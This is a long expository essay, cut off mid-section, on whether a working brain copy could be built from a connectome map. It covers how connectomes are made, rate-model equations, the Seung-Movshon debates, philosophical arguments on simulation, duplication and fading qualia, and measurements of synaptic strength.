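# Whether a brain can be copied from its wiring

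## Neurons, synapses and maps of the brain's wiring

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the contacts, called synapses, through which they act on one another. The first connectome, of a worm about a millimetre long, appeared in 1986. Since 2024 researchers have published several of the adult fruit fly, whose brain has about 140,000 neurons, and they have mapped small pieces of mouse and human cortex in similar detail. These maps give practical importance to the old question of whether a good enough map would allow someone to build a working copy of the brain it came from.

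The attempt to build such copies in software is called whole brain emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of people working directly on it at under 500 worldwide. The report, which follows up a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, describes large gains in mapping brains, recording their activity and simulating them. It also lists two unsolved problems: how to infer what a circuit does from its structure, and which biological details a faithful copy needs.

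A neuron is a cell that receives and sends signals. It collects them on branching fibres, the dendrites, and sends its own along another fibre, the axon, which also branches and may reach thousands of other cells. Incoming signals push the voltage across the cell's membrane up or down. When the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a pulse lasting about a millisecond that travels down the axon. (Some neurons, including many in the worm, do without spikes and pass on smoother changes of voltage.)

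At a chemical synapse, a gap of about 10 to 20 nanometres separates the axon of one neuron from the next cell. When a spike arrives, the axon releases a chemical transmitter from tiny bubbles called vesicles. The transmitter crosses the gap, binds to receptors on the receiving cell and changes its voltage. This can make the receiving cell more likely to spike (excitation) or less likely (inhibition). The size of the voltage change is the synaptic strength, which differs from synapse to synapse. Some neurons also share gap junctions, direct electrical links that are hard to see in most connectome images.

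The wiring of a nervous system is the pattern of which neurons form synapses on which others. It does not include the strength of those synapses.

### Making a connectome

Ordinary light microscopes cannot resolve the thinnest fibres, so most mapmakers use electron microscopes. They fix the brain chemically after death, stain it and slice it. Jain and Lichtman (2026), in *From Pixels to Minds*, describe two ways to slice it. In one, a machine cuts sections a thousandth the thickness of a hair and collects them on a tape, and the microscope images them one by one. In the other, the microscope images the top of a solid block, a blade shaves off that layer, and the cycle repeats.

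*Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, a 2026 paper in *Nature*, shows how much labour it took to map a single female fly. The team cut the brain and the nerve cord, the insect's counterpart to a spinal cord, into 7,010 sections 45 nanometres thick. They imaged each at 4 nanometres per pixel, fine enough to show vesicles. Software stacked the images into a volume, and neural networks traced each cell from section to section. Tracing software tends to break one neuron into pieces or fuse two into one, so people have to check its work. For this map of 155,916 neurons, 155 proofreaders did about 38.6 person-years of work over three and a half years. At that rate, the 70 million neurons of a mouse would take some 17,000 person-years, and mouse neurons are bigger and harder to trace. The cost per neuron has fallen a lot, though. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate it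 at $16,500 for the original worm map and roughly $100 for recent work on larval zebrafish.

Another pair of networks detected the synapses. They found 78 percent of the real synapses, and 87 percent of their detections were correct. Matching each synapse to the two neurons it connects was harder, and only 18 percent of the detected synapses have an identified neuron on both sides. So even a whole-animal connectome is a sample of the animal's connections. The sample seems to be representative, because the relative synapse counts between known cell types agree well with those in maps of other flies.

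### From the map to an equation

A connectome can take the form of a matrix, a square table with one row and one column for every neuron. Suppose neuron 1 makes 12 synapses on neuron 2 and 3 on neuron 3, and neuron 2 makes 7 on neuron 3. With senders in the columns and receivers in the rows, the matrix of synapse counts is

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 12 & 0 & 0 \\ 3 & 7 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

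The positions of the nonzero entries are the wiring. The numbers are the synapse counts, which a microscope can supply.

According to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, the table for the fly brain has about 139,000 rows and as many columns, and most entries are 0 because most pairs of neurons do not touch. The zeros provide a great deal of information. The table has some 19 billion entries and the map has a little over 50 million synapses, so even if every synapse joined a different pair of neurons, more than 99.7 percent of the entries would be zero.

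To get from a table to activity, modellers need an equation. A standard one is

$$\tau \frac{dx}{dt} = -x + f(Wx + b)$$

Here $x$ is the list of firing rates, one for each neuron, in spikes per second. *Linear-Threshold Network Models for Describing and Analyzing Brain Dynamics* (2024) starts its derivation from a single synapse. If the synapse acts quickly, the input it delivers is roughly the sending neuron's firing rate multiplied by a constant. This constant, called the weight, represents the strength of the synapse. The matrix $W$ holds all the weights, and $W_{ij}$ is the weight for the effect of neuron $j$ on neuron $i$. Multiplying $W$ by $x$ adds up each neuron's inputs.

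The constant $b$ shifts that sum, so a negative $b$ works as a threshold. The response function $f$ turns the shifted sum into a firing rate. A common choice of $f$ is zero for any negative input, rises in a straight line above zero and stops at a ceiling, since no neuron can fire infinitely fast. The term $-x$ pulls the current rate towards the value given by $f$, and the time constant $\tau$ sets how long this takes. With steady input, about 63 percent of the remaining gap closes in each interval of length $\tau$.

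The equation simplifies neural activity by replacing separate spikes with an average rate, and modellers often let one $x$ stand for a population of neurons. It is still a convenient way to distinguish what a map supplies from what it does not.

**The weights, $W$.** The weight is zero wherever the map has no synapse, which settles most of the matrix, apart from any synapses the mapmakers missed. Often the map also gives the sign, positive for excitation and negative for inhibition. A neural network predicts each neuron's transmitter from the look of its synapses in the images, and the modeller assigns a sign to each transmitter. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026), a simulation of the fly, treats acetylcholine and dopamine as excitatory and GABA and glutamate as inhibitory. Such rules do not transfer well between species. *A connectomic resource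 for neural cataloguing and circuit dissection* (2025) uses a gene for handling glutamate to mark *excitatory* neurons in the larval zebrafish. A transmitter's effect depends on the receptor it binds to, and standard electron microscopy shows very little about receptors.

A wiring map does not fix the size of each nonzero weight, and modellers set it in quite different ways. The fly simulation multiplies every synapse count by the same constant throughout the nervous system. *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) takes the relative weights of the worm's gap junctions from its map. For chemical synapses, the modellers used the map only to determine which weights must be zero, and fitted the others to 22 recordings of activity in worms.

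The remaining terms, $\tau$, $b$ and $f$, describe how a neuron responds to its input, which depends on the cell's membrane and on its ion channels, the pores that let charge through. A table of connections includes none of them. In the three-neuron example, the map fixes six of the nine weights at zero, but the other three weights, the three time constants, the three thresholds and the shape of $f$ must come from elsewhere.

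The weight of a connection can determine whether a neuron fires at all. Suppose neuron 1 fires steadily at 10 spikes per second and neuron 2 has $b = -2$. If the weight between them is 0.1, the total input to neuron 2 is $0.1 \times 10 - 2 = -1$, and neuron 2 stays silent. If the weight is 0.5, the total is 3, and neuron 2 settles at 3 spikes per second. The matrix $C$ has the same entry for this connection, 12, in both cases.

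Researchers who map the brain's wiring agree that a map alone is not enough to simulate a brain. Jain and Lichtman, who have both spent years on connectomics, write that "structure alone is insufficient" for simulation, and list synaptic weights, channel conductances and the intrinsic properties of cells as the missing parameters. They hope that machine learning can infer many of these from recordings of activity. Researchers disagree about how much of the missing information the anatomy indirectly contains.

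### The maps that exist

Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate* recounts how the biologist Sydney Brenner and colleagues began slicing the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* and photographing the slices in the 1970s. Their 1986 map of its wiring was nearly complete. About ten worm datasets now exist, enough to compare individual worms.

Flies were mapped next. The Scientist describes a map of the larva's brain, and in October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the brain of an adult female. Two maps from 2026 join the brain to the nerve cord, which drives the legs and wings. One is the female map checked by the 155 proofreaders. The other, of a male, took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls the male map the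 largest brain map to date. Neither of the 2026 maps is quite complete, since both lack the lamina, a layer of visual tissue just behind the eye.

| Animal and part | Neurons | Synapses | State | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm *C. elegans*, whole nervous system | 302 | about 7,000 | First map 1986 | Scientific American |
| Fruit fly larva, brain | 3,016 | 548,000 | Complete | The Scientist |
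| Adult female fly, brain | 139,255 | over 50 million | Published 2024 | FlyWire |
| Adult female fly, brain and nerve cord | 155,916 | detection partial | Published 2026 | *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* |
| Adult male fly, brain and nerve cord | 166,700 | not given | Published 2026 | MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology |
| Larval zebrafish, brain and upper spinal cord | over 180,000 cell bodies | 30 million | Dataset released 2025 | *A connectomic resource for neural cataloguing and circuit dissection* |
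| Mouse, 1 mm³ of visual cortex | about 120,000 | 523 million | Piece only | Zanichelli and colleagues |
| Human, about 1 mm³ of temporal cortex | not given | not given | Piece only | Zanichelli and colleagues |

The pieces in the last two rows are much smaller than a whole brain. The human piece is 0.00007 percent of one. But Francis Crick wrote in 1979 that it was "no use asking for the impossible", and his example, quoted in an abstract on the seminar site World Wide, was the exact wiring diagram of a cubic millimetre of brain tissue along with the firing of all its neurons.

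### The dispute between Seung and Movshon

In 2012 the only complete connectome was the worm's, and neuroscientists disagreed about whether mapping more would be worth the expense. Two of them, Sebastian Seung of MIT and J. Anthony Movshon of New York University, debated the question at Columbia University on 2 April that year. National Geographic announced the event in *The Great Brain Debate* (2012) as a debate over whether brain maps were "the future of neuroscience or an empty promise".

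Seung had recently published a book with the subtitle *How the Brain's Wiring Makes Us Who We Are*. The journalist Gareth Cook, in *Sebastian Seung's Quest to Map the Human Brain*, reports the strong form of the idea, that mapping a person's connectome would capture their every memory, skill and passion. At the event, Seung claimed much less. The blog NeuroDojo's *Brainbrawl round-up* (2012) noted the retreat with approval. According to Hutton, in *Brain Brawl*, Seung argued that tracing all the connections was the best way to understand perception and memory, and perhaps to see what goes wrong in schizophrenia and autism. Seung hoped to map one cubic millimetre of mouse brain in a lifetime, and a map of that size existed by 2025.

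Movshon's best evidence was the worm. Neuroscientists had known its wiring for a quarter of a century but still lacked a comprehensive model of how its nervous system produces behaviour. Movshon said the connectome "by itself has not explained anything". Seung replied that the worm might be a special case, because its neurons are so hard to record from. Carl Zimmer, one of the moderators, saw a problem with this reply, since the difficulty of recording would not matter if wiring explained function.

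Cornelia Bargmann, who had studied the worm for two decades, thought Movshon's verdict too harsh. She told Scientific American that biologists had learned much of what they know about the worm's rapid behaviours "through and with the connectome". Martin Chalfie, for example, used the map to predict which neurons make the worm wriggle forwards or backwards after a touch, then destroyed those neurons with a laser and confirmed the prediction. But Chalfie used the map together with earlier research, and he needed the laser experiment to find out whether the prediction was right.

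Movshon debated the subject again in 2016, this time against Moritz Helmstaedter of the Max Planck Society. In the abstracts for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *CNS 2016 Debate* (2016), Movshon called knowledge of form alone "neither necessary nor sufficient" for understanding brain function. Helmstaedter answered that neuroscience had many theories of how the cortex computes but few experiments that could refute them, and that circuit structure might provide the missing evidence.

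Both debates were about understanding brains, and some of Movshon's objections are weaker when the aim is to copy one. For instance, Movshon complained that a connectome shows the connections of one particular animal, when the big questions concern what brains have in common. But someone copying that animal's brain needs exactly those connections. Copying also doesn't obviously require a theory of what the circuit computes, just as a scribe can copy a page in an unknown language if they can tell which marks belong to the writing.

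Another of Movshon's objections still holds. He cited work by Todd Sacktor suggesting that molecular switches inside neurons and at synapses help to maintain memories, and argued that connectomics would not show these switches. If a memory depends on such a switch, and the switch leaves no trace in the anatomy, a copy built from the map will lack that memory, however well anyone understands the circuit.

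## What counts as a copy of a brain

A copy might have all of the original brain's connections but lack one of its memories. Whether it counts as a copy of the brain depends on which features it must share with the original, and people who write about copying brains have at least four candidates in mind.

A copy may have the same wiring, so that every neuron has a counterpart and the counterparts connect in the same pattern. It may have the same internal causal organisation, so that the state of each part depends on the earlier states of the other parts in the same way. It may have the same behaviour, giving the same outputs for every history of inputs. Or it may have the same physical make-up, with the same kinds of material doing the same jobs. (A copy that matched the original molecule for molecule would have all four.)

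A circuit of three neurons is enough to show how these differ. Two sensory neurons, A and B, each make one synapse on a motor neuron, C. Each synapse delivers an input of 0.6, and C fires when its total input reaches 1, so it fires only when spikes from A and B arrive together.

Now double the strength of both synapses to 1.2. The wiring is exactly as it was, but C fires when either A or B does. An animal that used C to trigger an escape would now flee from either signal instead of waiting for both. Other replacements for the circuit keep and lose different things:

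| Replacement | Wiring | Causal organisation | Behaviour | Kind of material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same neurons, both synapses at 1.2 | Same | Different | Different | Same |
| Same neurons, plus a synapse from A to B too weak to have any effect | Different | Same | Same | Same |
| Three silicon units, connected and tuned like A, B and C | Same | Same | Same | Different |
| Five neurons that reach the same result by inhibition | Different | Different | Same | Same |
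| A chip that looks up the answer in a list of the four possible inputs | Different | Different | Same | Different |

In the five-neuron version, C fires by default, but either of two extra neurons can silence it. A switches off one of them and B switches off the other, so C still fires only when A and B are both active.

The lookup chip resembles Blockhead, a thought experiment that goes back to the philosopher Ned Block. Pelczar's *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* describes a version in which a computer replaces a person's brain, connects to the body's nerves by radio and runs an enormous set of spreadsheets. At each moment, the computer finds the row for the current state of the senses, reads off the next state of the muscles and opens the sheet listed in that row. The sheets happen to contain just the entries that make the body behave as it would have with its brain in place,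 though nothing in the computer resembles a network of neurons.

Pelczar defends the view that only the relation between a brain's inputs and outputs matters to the mind, which implies that Blockhead has a mind. Most functionalists disagree. Functionalists hold that mental states depend on causal roles and not on any particular material, and mainstream functionalism also requires the processing between input and output to match. Organicists hold that only a living organism can have a mind like a human one. The positions Pelczar describes therefore make the mind depend on behaviour, causal organisation or material, and none makes it depend on wiring alone. On these views, copying a brain's wiring helps to copy its mind only if it also reproduces one of those three.

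### Simulating a forest fire and duplicating one

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) thought that a machine with the brain's causal powers could have a mind, but a computer that only simulates a brain could not. He didn't explain which causal powers a mind requires. It can't require all of them, because a machine with every causal power of a Chinese speaker's brain would also have that person's memories and moods, which aren't needed to understand Chinese.

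In *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* (2026), the philosopher Johannes Brinz makes this point and proposes to solve the problem by using scientific models to determine which powers are relevant. He defines a model as a piece of mathematics with two interpretations. One assigns a measurable property to each variable and parameter. The other names the causal processes that make the variables change as the equations require. The same mathematics can belong to several models. For example, Kepler's equations describe planets moving under gravity, but they can also describe an electron in a hydrogen atom if the positions are those of the electron and the process is electrical attraction.

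Given a model of a target, a system simulates the target if the system's measurable properties map onto the model's mathematical states. It duplicates the target if it also has the particular properties, and runs on the particular processes, that the model names. A duplicate is therefore one kind of simulation, and most simulations don't meet these extra conditions.

Brinz's example is a simple model of a forest fire. The forest is a grid in which 0 stands for empty ground, 1 for a tree and 2 for a burning tree. At each step a tree next to a burning tree catches fire, a burning tree turns into empty ground, and everything else stays the same. Three systems can follow these rules.

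A laptop can run a model of a forest fire using pairs of capacitors in its memory. Two discharged capacitors represent empty ground, and the two ways of charging just one of them represent a tree and a burning tree. The charges follow the mathematics, but nothing burns, so the laptop only simulates the fire. Students can also run the model with candles on a chessboard, lighting and removing them by hand according to the rules. The candles really are unburned or burning, as the model requires, but this is still only a simulation because the fire spreads by the students following instructions. If the students instead use matches, placed so closely that each lights its neighbours, they can light one and stand back. The board then duplicates a forest fire, because the fire spreads by heat, the process named in the model.

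For brains, Brinz works from a 2008 model by Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman of the thalamus and cortex, with a million spiking neurons and half a billion synapses. It has two equations for each neuron and four for each synapse, or more than two billion in all. Izhikevich and Edelman ran it on a cluster of 60 processors, which makes their program a simulation. To duplicate a brain relative to this model, a system would have to meet six criteria:

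1. It has vast numbers of parts with the capacitance, voltage and current of neurons, and vast numbers with the measurable properties of synapses.
2. The neuron-like parts produce spikes.
3. Its activity runs on the movement of ions.
4. Dopamine and enzymes regulate the synapse-like parts.
5. The strength of those parts changes with activity, both briefly and for long periods.
6. The parts connect to one another in the appropriate way.

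Only the sixth is about wiring. According to Brinz, existing devices seem to meet each of the others separately, but no neuromorphic computer (a machine with physical counterparts of neurons and synapses) comes close to meeting them all.

Someone could object that a copy needs only the brain's computations, not its chemistry. Brinz accepts that computations don't depend on a particular material. An AND gate, for example, outputs a 1 only when both its inputs are 1, much as C does. A magnetic AND gate duplicates an electronic one relative to the model of an AND gate, but not relative to a model of electrical currents.

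Brinz argues that an ordinary digital computer fails to duplicate even the computations of a neural network. It stores the activity of each simulated neuron as a pattern of charge, usually across 32 capacitors, so when the activity rises by half, no voltage in the machine rises by half. By this standard, a chip that stores each weight as an electrical resistance can duplicate the computations, and so can a teaching model Brinz describes, built from wooden levers, strings and pulleys.

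Brinz considers the objection that the number stored across 32 capacitors might be real in the same way as temperature, which is real and measurable even though no single molecule has one. Brinz answers that the number depends on a convention. Under a different coding scheme the same charges would stand for another number, whereas changing from Celsius to Fahrenheit never changes which of two rooms is warmer. Brinz also rejects the idea that a computer contains virtual neurons whose virtual voltages could serve instead. A virtual voltage isn't a voltage, and the same computation could represent trees on fire or patients with an infection, so it doesn't determine which virtual objects exist.

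Requiring some physical quantity to rise in proportion is strict, and a defender of digital copies could reasonably ask why proportion matters if each part still depends on the others in the right way. But Brinz also argues, without relying on proportion, that the capacitors representing two connected neurons are in no closer causal contact than those representing two unconnected ones. If so, a digital copy may reproduce the brain's wiring only in its program and not in the machine.

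On this account, something is a copy of a brain only relative to a model. Brinz defends this with the example of hearts. An artificial heart of metal and ceramic pumps blood, while a heart printed from human cells has the right tissue but cannot pump. Each duplicates a human heart relative to a different model. Nobody has to write the model down first, since matches on a board duplicate a forest fire even if a student lights them for fun. A duplicate only has to stay within the model's margin of error, though it is hard to say how narrow that margin should be for a brain.

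A last objection is that this counts too many things as copies. If a forest fire in Germany duplicates one in Portugal under a model that includes only the trees, then Germany would seem to duplicate Portugal. Brinz replies that the model is of a fire and supports no conclusions about countries, so neither country can count as a duplicate relative to it. Similarly, a connectome is a table of connections with no rule for how activity changes, so it isn't yet a model in this sense, and no system can duplicate a brain relative to it.

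### The argument from wiring to mind

The case for copying a mind from its wiring comes down to three steps:

1. A mind depends on the brain's internal causal organisation, so that two systems with the same organisation have the same mind.
2. The wiring of a brain fixes that organisation.
3. So a system with the same wiring has the same mind.

"The same mind" means a mind with exactly the same qualities. As Hauskeller (2012) points out in *My Brain, My Mind, and I*, two copies of a book can have exactly the same words and still be two books, and how to count minds after copying is a separate problem. On this reading, the conclusion follows if both premises are true.

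The best-known defence of premise 1 is David Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). It defines a system's functional organisation by the number of its components, the states each can be in, and how each state depends on the inputs and the earlier states of all the components. What the components are made of doesn't matter. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they are in corresponding states and share this organisation in enough detail to determine everything they are disposed to do. Chalmers thinks the level of neurons is probably detailed enough. He claims that functional isomorphs have the same conscious experiences, as a matter of natural law.

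Chalmers argues that systems with the same functional organisation have the same kind of experience. He starts by supposing that this is false, so that there could be a silicon isomorph of a conscious person, called Robot, with no experience at all. He then imagines the person at a basketball game, looking at bright red and yellow uniforms, while surgeons replace the neurons one at a time with chips. Each chip turns the same electrical and chemical inputs into the same outputs as the neuron it replaces. The person's organisation, speech and behaviour stay the same throughout, and by the end the person has become Robot. If Robot has no experience, the person's experience must have disappeared at some point during the replacement.

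If the experience vanished all at once, then replacing a single neuron, or even a few molecules within one, would wipe out a rich field of experience, and no other law of nature has a jump like that. If it faded instead, then someone halfway along, called Joe, sees only a tepid pink but sincerely reports bright red. Joe is conscious and rational, and his thinking works as well as it ever did, but he is wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe, and concludes that the experience doesn't fade and that Robot is conscious.

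A companion argument is about the character of experience. If a person saw red where a silicon isomorph saw blue, then somewhere in the series two systems would differ in no more than a tenth of their parts but have noticeably different experiences. Surgeons could install that tenth in the person's head as a backup circuit with a switch. Each flip of the switch would change the person's experience from red to blue or back, but the person would never notice. Chalmers presents both arguments as showing what someone who denies the principle must accept, not as proofs of the principle.

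### Replies to the replacement argument

Searle had already described the same operation and imagined a grimmer outcome. The doctors hold up a red object. The patient, who is going blind, wants to cry out, but hears their own voice calmly report seeing it. This patient is right about their own experience but has lost control of their behaviour. Chalmers replies that no part of the system could be having these horrified thoughts. The remaining neurons are doing just what they did when the person was enjoying the game, and Searle doesn't think that the silicon is having the new thoughts. This seems a good answer for anyone who accepts that a change in belief requires some change in how the brain functions.

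Searle's objection to simulation in general is harder to dismiss. In a passage reproduced in the University of St Andrews' *Objections and Responses*, he considers a computer that simulates the firing of every neuron. If it captures only the "formal structure" of the firings, he says, it leaves out the brain's ability to produce mental states. This denies premise 1, but he gives no reason there why the causal powers of neurons should matter beyond their effects on one another, and Chalmers's argument challenges the assumption that they do.

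The philosopher Andreas Mogensen gives a more careful reply in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025), which looks for an option between sudden loss and fading. Suppose that an experience is a certain brain-wide pattern of neural activity, in the way that water is H₂O and not any clear, drinkable liquid. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity, because no sharp line separates a brain from a partly silicon assembly. Halfway through the replacement, there is no fact of the matter about whether Joe has the original vivid experience, and he definitely has no other experience in its place, so he is not mistaking a dim experience for a bright one.

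Some philosophers think that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can locate, and on their view the experience would still have to end at one particular neuron. In an earlier working paper, *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2024) answers them with an analogy. If someone writes "Kim is wearing brightly coloured yellow socks" again and again, pressing more lightly each time, the writing gets fainter until there is no sentence left, but the socks it describes never get less bright.

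Mogensen's reply runs into trouble if the surgeons replace all the neurons for vision first. One would then expect Joe to lose his sight, keep his hearing and fail to notice, which is the kind of error Chalmers finds incredible. To avoid this, Mogensen has to say that the parts of an experience are conscious only as parts of the whole, so that vision can't disappear by itself. The working paper calls the reliance on this assumption the greatest weakness of the reply. Mogensen has shown that someone can consistently reject Chalmers's conclusion, but only by accepting two disputed claims, one about vagueness and one about the unity of experience.

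Mazviita Chirimuuta, a philosopher of neuroscience, doubts that the operation could even begin. In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, she argues that a description rich enough to account for a brain's behaviour could not feasibly run in a very different material. What a transmitter does depends on the shapes of particular proteins and how tightly molecules bind to them. Evolution would be expected to favour the use of such properties because they save energy, and imitating them in another material would take far more energy. In a 2024 book that Brinz quotes, Chirimuuta applies the point to Chalmers. She writes that a perfect stand-in for a neuron would have to be "something more like a duplicate", which electronics would not provide.

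Chalmers can answer that if silicon can't do a neuron's job, no silicon isomorph exists and the principle doesn't apply to silicon. As Mogensen also notes, the principle is conditional: *if* a system has the same organisation, it has the same experiences. Premise 1 could therefore be true even if Chirimuuta is right about materials, but it would then be of little use to someone who wants to copy a brain into a computer.

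The doubt is greater for a program on a conventional computer than for chips that replace neurons. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, grants that a simulated rainstorm isn't wet, but argues that a simulated computer is a computer and that consciousness carries over in the same way, because it depends only on organisation. This argument requires the program's elements to count as real components that affect one another. Shiller (2026), in *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment*, observes that specific circuits in a brain keep specific jobs over time, whereas conventional computers reuse general-purpose hardware for many tasks, but leaves open how much this matters to having a mind. If it matters a great deal, even a perfect digital simulation of every neuron could lack the organisation that premise 1 is about.

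### From wiring to organisation

Even if all of these objections fail and premise 1 is true, premise 2 can still be false. In the three-neuron circuit, doubling the strength of two synapses changed the organisation but not the wiring, so wiring does not logically determine organisation. Premise 2 is therefore a claim about how real brains are built. It might be true because neurons with the same place in the wiring always end up with the same synaptic strengths and the same response to their inputs, or because they differ too little to matter. That is mostly a question for measurement, and it can't be settled by thought experiments about silicon neurons.

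Chalmers's replacement argument does not support copying a mind from a wiring map, and he never claims that it does. The replacement chips copy everything a neuron does to its neighbours, not only which neighbours it has. In the later paper, Chalmers requires each computational element to match its neuron's input and output perfectly, and requires the same for any relevant parts of the brain that are smaller than neurons or aren't neurons. The scan has to record the "character" of the connections as well as their layout, and the computer model needs an accurate account of how neurons behave. The argument therefore starts from a system that already has the right organisation, and whether a wiring map can provide such a system is in dispute.

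The two premises also matter to different people. Researchers who want a simulated fly that walks and grooms like the real one can ignore premise 1, because they need only the fly's behaviour, not its experiences, if it has any. They do need the map, plus anything they add to it, to get the organisation roughly right. Someone hoping to survive as an upload needs both premises. If premise 2 were true and premise 1 false, a map of that person's brain would be enough to build a machine that talked and acted just as they do, but the machine might not experience anything.

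A defender can make premise 2 easier to believe by adding more information to the map, such as synapse counts, if they track synaptic strength, or measurements of how each type of cell responds to its inputs. But the defender then concedes that the wiring alone was not enough.

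## What synaptic strength is and how much of it anatomy shows

Whether synapse counts track synaptic strength depends on what makes one connection stronger than another. (A connection here means all the synapses that one neuron makes on another, so it has a single entry in the weight matrix $W$.)

Axons release transmitter in packets, one per vesicle, at spots on their membrane called release sites. In the simplest model of a connection, a spike gives every site the same independent chance of releasing one packet, and every packet changes the receiving cell's voltage by the same amount. The average response to a spike is then

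$$\text{mean strength} = n \times p \times q$$

Here $n$ is the number of release sites in the connection, $p$ is the release probability (the chance that a site releases its packet when a spike arrives), and $q$ is the voltage change that one packet causes at the receiving neuron's cell body.

Suppose connections A and B both have five release sites. In A, $p$ is 0.2 and $q$ is 0.2 millivolts, so the mean strength is 0.2 millivolts. In B, $p$ is 0.8 and $q$ is 0.4 millivolts, so the mean strength is 1.6 millivolts. B is eight times as strong as A, but if each synapse has only one release site, a microscope will show five synapses in each connection.

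Two connections with the same mean strength can also differ. Connection C in the table has the same mean as A, but it releases packets more reliably, and each packet has a smaller effect.

| Connection | $n$ | $p$ | $q$ (mV) | Mean response (mV) | Chance that a spike has no effect | Mean response to a second spike (mV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 33% | 0.16 |
| B | 5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.03% | 0.32 |
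| C | 5 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.03% | 0.04 |

A spike has no effect when all five sites fail, which happens with probability $(1-p)^5$. The last column assumes that each site holds one packet and has no time to reload before the second spike. By then, B has used up most of its packets, so it is only twice as strong as A.

A synapse's response can weaken or strengthen during a burst of spikes. *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex* (Eichler, Kruse and colleagues, 2025) describes both effects. In short-term depression, repeated firing weakens the response, often because vesicles run out and take time to be replenished. In short-term facilitation, calcium builds up in the axon and strengthens the response. Both effects last from milliseconds to seconds, and the balance between them depends largely on release probability and the supply of vesicles. A model with one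 fixed weight per connection leaves out these changes.

The position of a synapse also matters, because its signal shrinks as it travels along the dendrite to the cell body. Markram, Lübke, Frotscher and colleagues (1997), in *Physiology and anatomy of synaptic connections between thick tufted pyramidal neurones*, simulated this for eight large neurons from rat cortex. On average, less than a tenth of the voltage change in the dendrite reached the cell body, and the effect of the same packet there varied up to tenfold with the synapse's position. Unlike $p$, this position is visible in a connectome. A modeller can calculate the loss from the neuron's shape and the electrical properties of its membrane, but the images don't show the electrical properties.

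### Measuring release in living tissue

To measure the strength of a connection, physiologists keep a thin slice of brain alive, put electrodes into two neurons, make one spike and record the voltage in the other. Hardingham, Read and colleagues did this in the visual cortex of young rats for *Quantal Analysis Reveals a Functional Correlation between Presynaptic and Postsynaptic Efficacy* (2010). They recorded from pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, and found a connection in about one in seven of the pairs they tested in layer 2/3, near the surface.

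They made the sending neuron spike once every ten seconds, at least 100 times, and plotted how often each size of response occurred. If all packets have the same effect, the responses cluster around evenly spaced values that correspond to zero packets, one packet, two packets and so on. The spacing between the clusters gives $q$, and the number of responses in each cluster helps determine $n$ and $p$.

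The average response of the 137 connections in layer 2/3 ranged from 0.042 to 2.9 millivolts, a 70-fold difference. The model fitted 50 of them. In those, $n$ ranged from 1 to 9, $p$ from 0.12 to 0.91 and $q$ from about 0.1 to 0.8 millivolts. Differences in $q$ accounted for 64 percent of the variation in strength and differences in $p$ for 34 percent, but differences in $n$ accounted for only 1 percent. (The first two overlap, because connections with a high $p$ also tended to have a high $q$.)

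If this held throughout the brain, counting release sites would reveal almost nothing about strength. But among 12 connections onto cells in layer 5, deeper in the cortex, strength was correlated with $n$ and not with $p$. The estimates of $n$ and $p$ are also less certain than those of $q$. As Hardingham and colleagues acknowledge, the product of $n$ and $p$ is easier to measure than either one, so overestimating $n$ means underestimating $p$. The simple model also did not fit most of the connections, perhaps because packets released at different sites had different effects.

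The release probability of a connection also depends on temperature and on the calcium around the cells. When Hardingham and colleagues recorded five connections at both room and body temperature, they found the same $n$ and a similar $q$, but a higher $p$ in the warmer tissue. More calcium also generally makes release more likely. *Shared and divergent principles of synaptic transmission between cortical excitatory neurons* reports that the calcium concentration in the fluid around the human brain can be as low as 1.2 millimolar. In *Structural Properties of Synaptic Transmission and Temporal Dynamics*, Rollenhagen, Ohana and colleagues (2018) kept their rat slices in fluid with at least 2 millimolar, so connections in a slice may be stronger than they were in the animal. Even a direct recording therefore measures the strength of a connection only under particular conditions.

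### Synapse counts

The fly simulation multiplies every synapse count by the same constant, so it treats a connection with 20 synapses as twice as strong as one with 10. This rule predicts strength poorly in rat cortex. Markram and colleagues recorded 138 connections between large pyramidal cells in layer 5 of two-week-old rats, with average responses from 0.15 to 5.5 millivolts. They reported a 20-fold range of strengths, although the largest of these responses is 37 times the smallest. For 19 of the connections, they also counted the places where the axon appeared to form a synapse on the other cell.

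The counts ran from four to eight, so even if strength had been proportional to count, the strongest connection would have been only twice as strong as the weakest. The correlation between count and response was 0.2, so count accounted for about 4 percent of the variation. Markram and colleagues concluded from their recordings and simulations that most of the range came from differences in release probability.

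This is good evidence against converting counts into strengths within one type of cortical connection, but weaker evidence against using counts across a whole connectome, where some connections have a single synapse and others have dozens. The counts ranged only from four to eight, which made a strong correlation unlikely to appear, and the sample of 19 was small.

Synapse count can also differ from $n$, because one synapse may have several release sites. The review *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* reports that where pyramidal cells synapse onto a type of inhibitory neuron, each active zone (the patch of axon membrane where vesicles release their transmitter) has about 6 release sites in humans and 1.6 in rats. The numbers come from *Human pyramidal to interneuron synapses are mediated by multi-vesicular release*, which compared 39 human connections, in tissue surgically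 removed from patients, with 26 from rats. Using the rat figure to convert human synapse counts into release sites would give less than a third of the right number.

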